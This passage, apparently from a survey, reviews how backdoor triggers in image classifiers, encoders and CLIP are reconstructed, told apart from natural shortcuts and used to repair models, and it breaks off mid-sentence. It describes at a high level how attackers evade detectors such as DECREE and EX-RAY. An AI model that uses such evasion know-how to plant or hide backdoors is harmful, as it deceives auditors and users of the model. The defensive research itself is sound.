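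Now suppose that one pixel outside the trigger is worth 2 points, perhaps because of something the model learned from ordinary pictures of the target class. This pixel and the four strong ones total 6 points, so the smallest working pattern has five pixels. It includes only four of the attacker's 16 pixels, and its overlap with the original is 4/17, or 0.24. The search correctly found the smallest working pattern, but a weaker search that stopped at the 12-pixel pattern would have come closer to the original.

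In a real network, the value of a pixel depends on the other pixels and on the picture, so the example shows only how a mismatch can arise. Wang and colleagues explain the larger mismatch in the Trojan models similarly. They suggest that an attack aimed at particular neurons also affects others, so a wider range of patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest of them.

### Many patterns for one backdoor

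If many patterns work, a search that starts from different random values should return different ones. Harikumar and colleagues tested this with a search that needs no target label. It looks for a patch that makes the model's outputs on all pictures as similar as possible, by minimising

Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖

over all pairs of patched pictures x′ⱼ and x′ₖ. They trained ten traffic-sign models, each with a different 2 by 2 patch of random colours as its trigger, and ran the search 50 times on each model.

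The 50 runs produced a variety of patches that were all equally effective, but only some resembled the original. When the researchers grouped the patches by colour, they usually found four to six clusters per model. The grouping method, k-means, divides any data into clusters, so the exact number means little. Still, the variety is striking for a trigger of only 12 numbers (four pixels with three colour values each).

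Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, had found the same thing with 3 by 3 triggers. Repeated searches on one model gave patterns that formed a continuous set, and many of these worked better than the original. Qiao and colleagues concluded that a single reconstructed trigger cannot reliably come close to the original when this set is wide, and tried to recover the whole set instead. They trained small networks, called generators, that turn random numbers into triggers. Each generator minimises

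max(0, β − F) − α · H

where F is the average probability that the model gives the target when the trigger is present, β is the level that F should reach, and H estimates how varied the generated triggers are. Once the triggers are strong enough, the first term is zero and the generator can only improve by producing a wider variety. The weight α needs some care. If it is too low, the generator produces a few patterns over and over, and if it is too high, many of its patterns do not work.

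The main test used 51 black-and-white patterns, each implanted in a separate model. They represent all 512 possible patterns, leaving out any that were rotations, reflections or colour inversions of another. In plots of a few hand-picked cases, the result of a single search looks little like the original trigger. The model poisoned with a checkerboard also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. The pixel error between the two checkerboards is as large as possible, although their masks overlap completely and both activate the backdoor. The model may have learned that neighbouring pixels alternate without learning which of them are black.

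Qiao and colleagues call the set of triggers a distribution, but they leave open how a trigger's probability should depend on its success rate. Their evidence therefore shows that many triggers work, but an auditor cannot use it to judge which of them an attacker is more likely to have planted. The method also needs the approximate size of the trigger, which an auditor would not know. However, it clearly identified the target class. The generated triggers succeeded more than 94.3% of the time for the true target and less than 5.8% for any other class, so an auditor could learn the target from a pattern that looks nothing like the original.

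The alternative triggers that Sun and colleagues built by hand extend this finding to larger photographs. Their implanted trigger was a 30 by 30 square of random colours. They poisoned classifiers in three ways: the usual way, with a "hidden trigger" method whose poisoned pictures do not show the trigger, and with a "clean-label" method that leaves the labels correct. They compared their own patches with the implanted trigger, with triggers from Qiao and colleagues' generators, and with random pieces cut from the same altered pictures. These are the success rates:

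| Poisoning method | Classes | Made by hand | Implanted | Qiao and colleagues' method | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2 | 98.80% | 91.60% | 65.29% | 20.39% |
| Usual | 5 | 89.20% | 72.60% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 99.80% | 94.00% | 54.92% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 82.30% | 74.55% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 93.80% | 90.00% | 35.90% | 8.23% |
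| Clean-label | 5 | 67.90% | 58.95% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

The handmade patches beat the implanted trigger in all six cases. The two-class tests used only 50 pictures, so a 7-point lead there is about four pictures. At least one of the handmade figures is also for the best of several patches. Even so, patches very different from the original were clearly about as effective. The generators did much worse than in Qiao and colleagues' own experiments, perhaps because a 30 by 30 trigger has 2,700 colour values, compared with 27 for a 3 by 3 trigger.

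When Sun and colleagues planted triggers of different colours, the patches of strong colour that appeared in the altered pictures mostly matched the colour of the trigger. This failed for a trigger of random noise and for a black-and-white trigger on a classifier that had to recognise pandas, where no suspicious colour stood out. With stronger alterations they still obtained two noisy patches that worked on 88.60% and 83.00% of pictures, compared with 75.80% for the original trigger. Both patches looked completely different from the original.

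The researchers also tested whether other people could use the method to identify poisoned classifiers. Fifteen participants with a computer science background, in three groups of five, each judged whether 50 classifiers from the TrojAI programme were poisoned. The group that used the full method was right 89% of the time. A group that worked from ordinary adversarial examples, without the noise-resistant version of the classifier, was right 68% of the time. The third group saw only maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier and was right 52% of the time, close to guessing. Triggers made by the first group worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. Five people per group is a small sample, but this gap is large and agrees with the researchers' own failure to break clean classifiers. The gap may not hold for patches found by a different search, since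 some patterns do control clean models.

### Overlap scores in two larger comparisons

Pang and colleagues ran four search methods on models from eight kinds of attack. The implanted trigger was a 3 by 3 square with a norm of 9. One attack added a separate module to the network to recognise the trigger, without changing the network's weights. On models from this attack, the patterns from Neural Cleanse and TABOR did not overlap the trigger. For the other attacks with a fixed trigger position, the average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.89 with Neural Cleanse, 0.13 to 0.70 with TABOR, 0.31 to 0.70 with ABS, and 0.17 to 0.30 with DeepInspect, which uses a generator. Pang and colleagues conclude that these methods recover triggers related but not identical to the implanted one.

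The norms and overlaps were often inconsistent. For one attack, Neural Cleanse returned patterns with an average norm of 8.63, close to the true 9, but an overlap of only 0.13. For another, the norm was 2.64, less than a third of the true value, but the overlap was 0.89. A faint mask over most of the right pixels would give such a result. The ABS patterns had norms between 16.00 and 17.91 for every attack, which suggests that the norm depends more on the method's settings than on the trigger.

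*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 public competition of the same name, which had separate contests for identifying the target and locating the trigger. The contest for locating triggers used 2,000 backdoored image classifiers, each with a rectangular trigger of random colours that had its own size and position. The teams received 500 of the classifiers with the correct masks, and the organisers scored their predictions on another 1,000 by the same overlap measure, written as a percentage. The top three teams scored 28.4, 28.1 and 11.1, and Neural Cleanse scored 6.6. The winning team also won the contest for identifying the target, where it was right for 98.6% of the networks, so knowing the target evidently did not make the trigger easy to find.

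A score of 28.4 is better than it may seem. The winning team's predictions overlapped the true rectangle most of the time, and shifting a 4 by 4 trigger by one pixel both horizontally and vertically would lower the score to 39. However, the score depends only on the mask, so teams did not have to recover any colours. They also had hundreds of solved examples to learn from, which an auditor would not have.

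Alternative triggers might explain the low scores, since a search can return a pattern other than the planted one if the network responds to several. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they trained the networks to behave normally when the input contained an incorrect trigger. This should make alternative triggers rarer, though it cannot exclude every pattern that a search might find. To make the backdoors hard to detect, they also trained the networks to resemble clean ones, so the scores may be lower than for ordinary backdoors.

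### When the search comes close

Some searches recovered patterns close to the original. The Neural Cleanse patterns for MNIST, GTSRB and YouTube Face were in the right place and had 75% to 92% of the implanted trigger's norm, and Wang and colleagues did not have to pick them out of a larger set. These cases were favourable because the trigger was a plain white square, always in the same corner, and at least 10% of the training pictures contained it.

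Harikumar and colleagues report close matches for triggers with random colours. For each of their ten models, they generated 50 reconstructed patches and took the one nearest to the original. The pixel error ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, with an average of 0.17. They call these patches almost identical to the originals, which is too generous, since an error of 0.17 is about 43 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary picture. Some of the closeness also comes from choosing the best of 50. Two patches of random colours differ by about 0.41 on average, but the nearest of 50 random patches would typically be only about 0.25 from the original. The reconstructed patches were closer than that, so the search probably found the region around the implanted trigger in at least some runs.

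The researchers had to compare all 50 patches with the original to find the nearest one. An auditor without the original could not have identified it, because all 50 worked equally well and were the same size.

An auditor can still repeat the search, and if the runs return several different patterns for one target, most of them are probably not what the attacker planted. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. In the invented example with the extra pixel, every successful search for the smallest pattern would return the same five pixels, including one that the attacker didn't plant.

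## Telling an implanted trigger from a shortcut learned from clean data

An attacker may have implanted a small pattern that reliably controls a classifier, or the classifier may have learned it from clean data. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) put a patch of 25 by 25 pixels in the top left corner of hummingbird pictures, and a clean photo classifier labelled 78% of them "junco", another small bird. Enlarged, the patch looks something like a junco's eyes and beak. It would cover 1.2% of a picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, leaving nearly all of the hummingbird visible.

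### How a clean model comes to have triggers

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training pictures. If a certain beak appears in most junco pictures and in few others, the model can give the beak so much weight that it labels a hummingbird as a junco when that beak is added to the picture. Liu and colleagues consider such triggers inevitable. They point out that if someone replaces 80% of a picture with part of a picture from another class, almost any model will predict that other class. Models differ in how small the replaced part can be while still changing the prediction.

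The trigger reconstructed from a clean model can be very small when two classes are nearly alike. Many models in the TrojAI programme classify synthetic traffic signs, and in one clean model two of the classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS searched for a trigger that changes the model's prediction from one sign to the other and found a patch resembling the target sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

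Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), also trace natural triggers to a strong pattern in the training data that goes with one label, and they add a geometric account that covers implanted triggers too. Suppose an image has only three pixels, with brightnesses x, y and z, and the trigger sets z to 0.9. Every stamped image then lies on the plane z = 0.9. If the model assigns that whole plane to one class, the trigger works on every image. They prove that a trigger that always works, in a model with no other triggers, corresponds to exactly one such flat region. The assumption of no other triggers is unrealistic, since searches usually find many working patterns for one backdoor, but the geometric account is still helpful.

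Networks can form flat regions because their activation functions, which turn a neuron's input into its output, usually consist of straight pieces. The most common one, ReLU, outputs max(0, x), which is one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones. If a layer's neurons all stay on the same piece, the layer behaves like a linear function. In a backdoored test network, the neurons that carried the backdoor moved to the positive piece when the trigger was present, but not on clean pictures. Whether a network forms a flat region depends on chance events in training, so two equally accurate networks can differ.

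The paper's training method, NONE, finds neurons that stay on one piece, resets them, and discards the training images that activate them abnormally. It cut the average success rate of implanted triggers from 93.34% to 1.91%. On four networks trained on clean data, it cut the success rate of natural triggers only from 71% to 41%. Flat regions seem to explain much less about natural triggers than about implanted ones. This makes sense if natural triggers use features that the network needs for its normal task, because resetting a few neurons would not remove those features. NONE also has to run during training, so it cannot help an auditor who receives a finished model.

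### A survey of normally trained models

To find out how common natural triggers are, Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 models that their makers had trained in the ordinary way. Twenty classified ImageNet photographs, 20 classified the small pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 14 classified text, and two analysed computer code. The researchers took 20 known types of implanted backdoor and looked for natural triggers of the same form. For pictures, they searched for a change g that minimises

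ℓ(t, f(g(x))) + λ · k · (d / β)ᵇ

where ℓ is the same kind of loss as in Neural Cleanse, d measures how much g changes the picture, and β is the largest change allowed. The exponent b is above 1, so the penalty rises steeply near the limit. They counted a natural trigger only if it changed the picture no more than an implanted trigger of the same type.

The table gives average success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. For triggers that must work on every class, each model's rate is the highest among the five or six targets tried. Guessing would give about 10%.

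| Type | What the trigger does | All classes | One source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a fixed area with a fixed pattern | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic | Places a patch that varies with the picture | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, chosen for each picture | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| Composite | Replaces half the picture with another image | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 31.50% | 44.50% |
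| Invisible | Adds faint noise that encodes a text | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Overlays a faint image or random pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Filter | Applies a photo filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| DFST | Gives the picture a sunrise style | 89.78% | 96.64% |

Plain patches worked at least 75.89% of the time in all 20 models. WaNet differs less clearly from the other types than Tao and colleagues conclude. They call it the only type in the table without a natural counterpart, because its kind of warping does not occur in real pictures. But with one source class it reached 44.50%, close to the 46.99% for the input-aware type, which they count as having one. The composite result also means little, as they largely concede, because pasting half of another picture over the original will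 usually change the model's answer.

In an ImageNet model, a dynamic trigger covering 6% of the picture, the same size as its implanted counterpart, made the model label every cat a bird. Adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped a text model's classification of 90% of film reviews. The researchers also found a type of trigger outside the 20 known attacks. It makes a fixed change to a picture's fine detail that looks like raindrops or ripples, and it worked 89.40% of the time on average.

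They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in each of the 56 models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the maskless search that some of the same researchers had developed found 65. Those three methods found only patches, which explains much of the difference.

To look for the cause, Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and then tried them on five networks of other designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, although a trigger that restyled the whole picture worked only about half the time on three of the networks. Retraining one network with smaller batches of pictures lowered the success rates by about 20% but left them at roughly 50% or higher. They conclude that the dataset is the main cause and that network design and training settings matter less. The transfer between networks shows that the triggers are not quirks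 of a single model. But the networks were all convolutional, and the researchers never changed the dataset, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the data from weaknesses that such networks share.

### Why handmade patches did not break clean classifiers

Sun and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their handmade patches controlled poisoned classifiers but not clean ones. Trigger size does not explain the difference, because their patches measured 30 by 30 pixels, nearly twice the area of the natural patch that controls VGG16.

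The search methods differ much more. Tao and colleagues adjusted a pattern until it worked on 100 or more pictures together, whereas the handmade procedure has no step that adjusts the patch to work better on other pictures. On clean classifiers, Sun and colleagues saw no obvious pattern at the strength of alteration that had exposed the backdoors, so they tripled the strength to get something they could cut out.

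The data may also have contributed. Their ImageNet classifiers had only a handful of classes, while VGG16 has 1,000, many of which look alike. Their user study used models from TrojAI's practice round, which had the simplest backdoors. Even so, the patches had some effect on the clean models. For two clean TrojAI classifiers, the paper reports only that they still classified more than half of the patched pictures correctly.

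Neither paper tried both searches on the same clean classifier, but the search method is probably the main reason their results differ. Optimized patches worked well on CIFAR-10 models with only ten classes, and *Training with More Confidence* reports natural triggers on two clean TrojAI networks that worked 72% and 54% of the time. The weaker search has an advantage for an auditor, because patches that cause misclassifications only in poisoned models help identify those models.

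### Comparing sizes across labels

Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse's comparison of pattern sizes on models from TrojAI's second round. It flagged 180 of 252 poisoned models (71%) and 332 of 552 clean ones (60%). A flag was about 1.2 times as likely on a poisoned model as on a clean one, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from it. Neural Cleanse had also flagged 23 extra labels in YouTube Face, an early sign of the same problem.

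Size can't reliably distinguish an implanted trigger from a shortcut learned from clean data because the sizes overlap. The implanted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, and a pattern that turns one blue octagon into another can easily be that small. ABS requires the auditor to choose an upper limit on size. With a limit of 900 pixels, it flagged 254 of 276 models with polygon triggers but also 218 of the 552 clean models. With a limit of 3,200, high enough for the largest implanted triggers, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

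In the third round, the organisers trained the models to resist adversarial examples, partly to suppress natural triggers. ABS still flagged 208 of 504 clean models. In the fourth round it flagged 355 of 504, because the organisers supplied far fewer clean pictures. It is easy to find a pattern that has to work on only a few pictures.

### Comparing with clean models

An auditor can also ask whether a clean model for the same task would give a similar result. The clearest contrast comes from encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which other people build classifiers. An encoder has no labels to compare. In a backdoored encoder, however, the trigger gives every picture nearly the same embedding. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, use this in a method called DECREE, which solves

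minimise |m| subject to average similarity > 0.99

where |m| is the size of the mask and the similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of two stamped pictures, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. DECREE divides the size by the largest possible value and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. On 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, it flagged two clean ones and missed three backdoored ones.

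Feng and colleagues show two reconstructed patterns for each of six settings, one from a clean encoder and one from a backdoored encoder. The implanted trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The patterns from backdoored encoders are small and concentrated towards that corner, while those from clean encoders are scattered over the whole picture. The small patterns are not copies of the square, which in one setting covered 9.8% of the picture while the reconstructed triggers averaged 3.7%.

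This contrast is much sharper than any Neural Cleanse or ABS achieved on the TrojAI classifiers, probably because a pattern that works is harder to find for a clean encoder than for a clean classifier. It has to make the encoder produce nearly the same output for all pictures, while in a classifier it only has to push them across the boundary of one class, which may already be close.

The fixed threshold can also miss implanted triggers. Green and purple squares gave sizes of about 0.08, close to the threshold, while white ones gave 0.037. An attacker who trained the encoder to keep stamped pictures less alike raised the size to 0.14 and escaped detection, although the attack's success rate fell from 99.73% to 69.90%. DECREE also missed an attack whose trigger spread over the whole picture.

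An auditor could test the reconstructed trigger on a clean model instead of comparing sizes. An implanted trigger should have almost no effect there. Feng and colleagues found that theirs raised the average similarity from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one, and Abad and colleagues found that implanted triggers succeeded only at chance level on clean classifiers. Natural triggers often work on other models too, as the survey of normally trained models showed. A pattern that works on the suspect model but fails on several clean ones is therefore decent evidence of tampering.

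Testing whether a trigger also works on clean models is not conclusive, because the survey searched for triggers on three networks at once, and a natural trigger found on only one network may transfer less well and look implanted. The auditor also needs clean models for the same classes, which a customer who could not afford to train a model is unlikely to have. If the poisoned pictures are in a public dataset, a reference model trained on that dataset will have the backdoor too.

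### Checking which features the pattern uses

EX-RAY asks how a pattern works inside the network. A natural trigger that turns hummingbirds into juncos should act through the features that ordinarily distinguish juncos from hummingbirds, and an implanted trigger should mostly act through others. The method starts with a trigger from another search, such as ABS, that turns a victim class V into a target class T. It then looks for the smallest set of features in one layer that can swap the two classes:

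h( M · a_T + (1 − M) · a_V ) = T

h( M · a_V + (1 − M) · a_T ) = V

Here a_V and a_T are the activations of pictures from the victim and target classes, h is the rest of the network, and M gives each feature a value between 0 (keep it) and 1 (replace it with the other picture's). Both conditions are needed because a trigger may work by suppressing features of the victim class rather than adding features of the target class.

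The search produces one mask, M₁, from clean pictures of the two classes. It produces another, M₂, from victim pictures with and without the trigger. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > θ · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Suppose a layer has five features and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If M₂ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5), the overlap is 1.5, which equals the sum of the smaller mask, so the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), the overlap is 0.5 out of 2, or 25%, so the trigger looks implanted. Because the search for masks is imperfect, EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask, used in place of the other, swaps the classifications more than 80% of the time. It treats a model as clean if all the triggers found in it look natural.

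A simpler comparison of activations does not tell the two kinds of trigger apart. Liu and colleagues expected pictures with a natural trigger to have activations close to those of the target class, but in their two examples the distance was larger for the natural trigger (0.74) than for the implanted one (0.59).

Adding EX-RAY to ABS reduced the number of clean models flagged in the second round from 218 to 19, but it also reduced the number of polygon-trigger models caught from 254 to 198. Adding it to Neural Cleanse reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 and correct detections from 180 to 127. In the official test for the fourth round, ABS alone had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and ABS with EX-RAY had 0.90.

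These collections contain a much larger share of poisoned models than an auditor would usually encounter. ABS with EX-RAY flagged 72% of the polygon-trigger models and 3.4% of the clean ones. If one model in 100 were poisoned, those rates would mean flagging 72 poisoned models and about 340 clean ones in every 10,000, so only about one flagged model in six would be poisoned.

EX-RAY can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one clean model, the two classes were so similar that an arbitrary smudge was enough to make the model confuse them. The smudge did not resemble the features that separate the classes, so EX-RAY classified it as an implanted trigger. In a poisoned model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the implanted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY therefore classified the trigger as natural and the model as clean.

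An attacker could choose such a trigger deliberately. Liu and colleagues tried a more direct attack, training a network so that pictures with the trigger produced activations like those of the target class. At a moderate setting, the network was 88% accurate and the detector flagged 20% of clean models. At the strongest setting that left the network usable, accuracy fell to 82% and the detector flagged 65% of clean models. The detector caught the poisoned model every time, presumably because the researchers loosened its threshold until it did.

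Abad and colleagues' 2026 method does not solve this problem for an auditor, because it requires the implanted trigger.

### False alarm or real weakness

Liu and colleagues count an alarm about a natural trigger as a false warning, and argue that backdoor detectors, like virus scanners, need to keep false warnings rare. They say a model's makers are not to blame for a trigger that exists because two birds look alike. They think users should reject a model with an implanted backdoor but can use one with natural triggers if they are careful. Tao and colleagues consider natural and implanted backdoors equally dangerous. They compare natural triggers to ordinary software bugs, which attackers exploit whether or not anyone introduced them deliberately, and their definition of a backdoor vulnerability does not mention how it arose.

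All six researchers who wrote *EX-RAY* also co-wrote the later survey, which suggests that the two papers address different questions. The junco patch is a real finding if the purpose of the audit is to learn whether someone could make the model fail with a small pattern, but a false alarm if the purpose is to learn whether someone tampered with the model.

Even for an audit of vulnerability, "equally dangerous" overstates the similarity between natural and implanted triggers. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger and target in advance and never needs to see the finished model, while someone who exploits a natural trigger needs access to a model to search and has to accept whatever pattern works. The natural patches in the CIFAR-10 models worked 88% of the time on average, while the implanted squares in the original Neural Cleanse experiments all worked more than 97% of the time.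 Sun and colleagues also showed that anyone with the model can find other triggers for an implanted backdoor, so people other than the one who planted it can use it.

Some natural triggers are not vulnerabilities either. Tao and colleagues require that a person would still recognise the original class after the change, but in their searches they limit how much the picture changes instead of testing this condition. The patch for the blue octagons resembled the symbol that defines the other sign. If it covers the original symbol, a person might also take the sign for the other one. An auditor should therefore look at the stamped pictures before reporting a weakness.

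An audit for tampering needs evidence of how a trigger arose. Tampering is more likely if the pattern fails on clean models and acts through unrelated features, but a natural trigger can also use unrelated features, as the confusing smudge does. An implanted trigger can also pass as natural, as the red polygon does, so a trigger that appears natural does not prove that nobody tampered with the model.

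The distinction can matter even to someone who only wants a safer model. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers they had found, then searched again. The average size of the smallest working pattern rose from 19 to 97 in the poisoned models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point in the poisoned models and by 2.8 points in the clean ones.

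## Using a reconstructed trigger to block inputs or repair the model

Wang and colleagues point out that some users who find a backdoor cannot switch to another model, because they depend on a particular pre-trained model or lack the data to train a new one. They therefore used the reconstructed trigger to defend infected models in three ways: filtering inputs, removing neurons, and retraining. They tested these defences against the implanted trigger, so their results show how much protection a user loses when the reconstruction is inexact.

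### Filtering inputs

The filter averages the activations of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, the same measure used to compare the two triggers. It blocks a picture if this average exceeds a threshold, which the user sets with clean pictures.

With a threshold that blocked 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of pictures with the implanted trigger on the four models that Wang and colleagues had poisoned themselves. On the two Trojan models, where the reconstructed and implanted triggers differed most, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. It missed many more when the threshold was set to block fewer clean pictures. Even 5% is high for daily use, because a face scanner would turn away one legitimate visitor in twenty. Wang and colleagues present the filter as a way to gain time while the user repairs the model.

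### Pruning neurons

Pruning a neuron means permanently setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger to rank the neurons, then pruned them from the highest rank down until that trigger stopped working.

In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons had been enough to activate the backdoor, but lower-ranked neurons could also activate it. In the YouTube Face model, this layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them were also used for ordinary recognition, so accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better, bringing the success rate below 1% in all four models with at most 8% of the neurons removed and less than 0.8 points of accuracy lost.

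Pruning failed on the Trojan Square model. After 30% of the neurons were pruned, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the implanted one still worked 87.3% of the time. A user who tested the model with only the reconstructed trigger would have concluded that the repair had mostly succeeded.

For example, suppose a model outputs the target label once its score reaches 3 points. The reconstructed trigger adds 4 points through neuron A, while the implanted trigger adds 4 through A and 5 through neuron B. Pruning A stops the reconstructed trigger, but the implanted one still adds 5 points through B, which is enough to produce the target label.

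### Unlearning

In unlearning, the user retrains the model on pictures that carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their correct labels. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training pictures (all of them for PubFig, which has few), stamped the trigger on a fifth of these, and went through the set once. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the implanted trigger and with no trigger at all. The table gives the success rate of the implanted trigger:

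| Model | Before | Retrained with reconstructed trigger | Retrained with implanted trigger | Retrained on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

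The largest loss of accuracy with the reconstructed trigger was 3.6 points, on the traffic signs. Both Trojan models became more accurate.

In the Trojan rows, retraining on clean pictures alone did almost as well as retraining with the reconstructed trigger, so these rows are weak evidence that a very inexact trigger is good enough. For Trojan Watermark, the reconstructed trigger made no measurable difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan attack depends on a few adjusted neurons, which retraining on clean pictures can reset. Their own poisoning changed every layer of the network and was harder to undo.

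This also explains why pruning and unlearning gave such different results on Trojan Square. Pruning removes only neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates in the chosen layer. Unlearning can change any weight in the network, including weights that only the implanted trigger uses. It isn't guaranteed to change those weights, however, and the Trojan Square backdoor was unusually fragile.

In the other four models, retraining on clean pictures alone left the attack success rate above 93%, so the reconstructed trigger was clearly responsible for the repair. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger instead of the implanted one left the success rate 0 to 6.7 points higher. The gap was largest for YouTube Face, even though the reconstructed trigger was nearly as large as the implanted one, so a user cannot predict the gap from how closely the sizes match.

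### How exact the trigger has to be

According to *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers have generally put little effort into exact reconstruction because rough triggers also repaired models. In the paper's extreme example, the defender knows the target and uses a randomly generated image as the "trigger" on the training pictures, and unlearning still brings the attack's success rate below 30%.

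That is weaker support for rough triggers than it seems, because an attacker who succeeds in up to three attempts out of ten still has a useful backdoor. The figure should also be compared with the result of retraining on clean pictures alone, which reduced Trojan Square's attack success rate to 10.91%.

Knowing the target is also a large assumption, since a poor reconstruction can point to the wrong one. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports such a case in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A reconstructed pattern consistently produced "television" in a backdoored model whose target was "banana". The same pattern produced "television" in the clean model too, so it was using an ordinary bias. Finding the true target required comparing the scores that the two models gave to every class, and an auditor may have no clean model for this. Choosing the wrong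 target can ruin the repair, since *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that editing a decoy target leaves the attack intact. The repair method in that paper unlearns with the recovered trigger if the trigger is compact and retrains on clean pictures if it is diffuse.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue that exact reconstruction matters more as attackers learn to hide triggers among an image's ordinary features, because an imprecise search recovers those features instead of the trigger. When they ran Neural Cleanse on face models, it tended to produce parts of a face. Their method, IsTr, goes through two stages before unlearning.

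The first stage of IsTr, Steps, trains a generator on a picture's correct label and reverses the sign of the result, which pushes the picture away from its own class. IsTr then records the class where the picture ends up. If pictures from one class change label unusually often and mostly to the same class, IsTr treats that pair of classes as suspicious. Because Steps does not look for a pattern that leads to a chosen target, it avoids a separate search for every target and is less likely to reproduce the target's ordinary features.

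The second stage limits where the search may place the pattern. The defender trains a second model on a small set of clean pictures, makes a change at location i, and computes

Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(xᵢ)‖

where f is the suspect model, f_s is the clean one, and xᵢ is the picture x with that change. IsTr keeps only locations with middling values of E. The researchers expect ordinary features to affect the output most, because the model trained on them longest, and meaningless noise to affect it least, with the trigger in between. This ordering is an assumption about how attackers train, and an attacker who trained the backdoor for longer might break it.

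The researchers tested seven combinations of data and attack. For six, they could measure the average pixel difference between the reconstructed and implanted triggers. The seventh used a smile as the trigger, so it had no fixed pattern to compare.

| Data and implanted trigger | Pixel difference | Misclassification with reconstructed trigger | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, several patches | 0.0026 | 99% | 0.04% |
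| Digits, one patch | 0.0052 | 99% | 0.10% |
| Traffic signs, one patch | 0.0224 | 94% | 0.13% |
| Faces, coloured square over the features | 0.0708 | 99% | 0.22% |
| Digits, stripes over the whole picture | 0.2290 | 99% | 2.17% |
| Traffic signs, stripes over the whole picture | 0.2897 | 82% | 2.60% |

Across all the attacks, closer reconstructions went with better repairs. Sun and colleagues take this as confirmation that precision improves repair. But each result comes from a different attack, and the two worst are both for stripes. Stripes over the whole picture may be hard to reconstruct and also hard to unlearn, without one causing the other. Testing the claim properly would mean repairing the same model with triggers of different precision, but the repair results cover only triggers reconstructed by IsTr. Every attack success rate after repair was below 3%, so repair worked well even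 against stripes, despite a pixel difference over 40 times that of the best patch on the same digits.

The evidence for better detection is stronger because several methods were tested on the same models. On traffic signs with stripes as the trigger, Neural Cleanse identified 10% of the poisoned classes and IsTr identified 83%. On faces with a smile as the trigger, the figures were 72% and 99%. On digits with a plain patch, both methods identified 99%. IsTr's advantage was largest where the trigger violated Neural Cleanse's assumptions. But the methods differ in many ways besides precision, so precision may not be the reason.

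The Neural Cleanse experiments come closer to a proper test of repair because they used the implanted and reconstructed triggers on the same models. The implanted trigger worked better, but by less than 7 points. An inexact trigger probably most needs to activate the backdoor, and a repair system for CLIP provides evidence for this.

### Repairing image-text and text models

CLIP compares embeddings of pictures and captions, so it can sort pictures into any classes described in words. With no fixed list of labels to try, *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) has to guess the target first, a step that *GARD* showed can go wrong. It adds one faint pattern, designed to cause misclassification, to all pictures and chooses the class whose share of the predictions rises most. In six backdoored models with "mushroom" as the target, the guess was right every time, but the margin varied greatly.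 Under one attack, the share for "mushroom" rose by 97.23 percentage points, while under another it rose by 26.38 and the share for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, rose by 25.99.

InverTune then reconstructs a mask and a pattern. Its objective rewards a match with the target's text and penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts in the picture's embedding. For the repair, it selects the layers and neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and retrains only those, minimising

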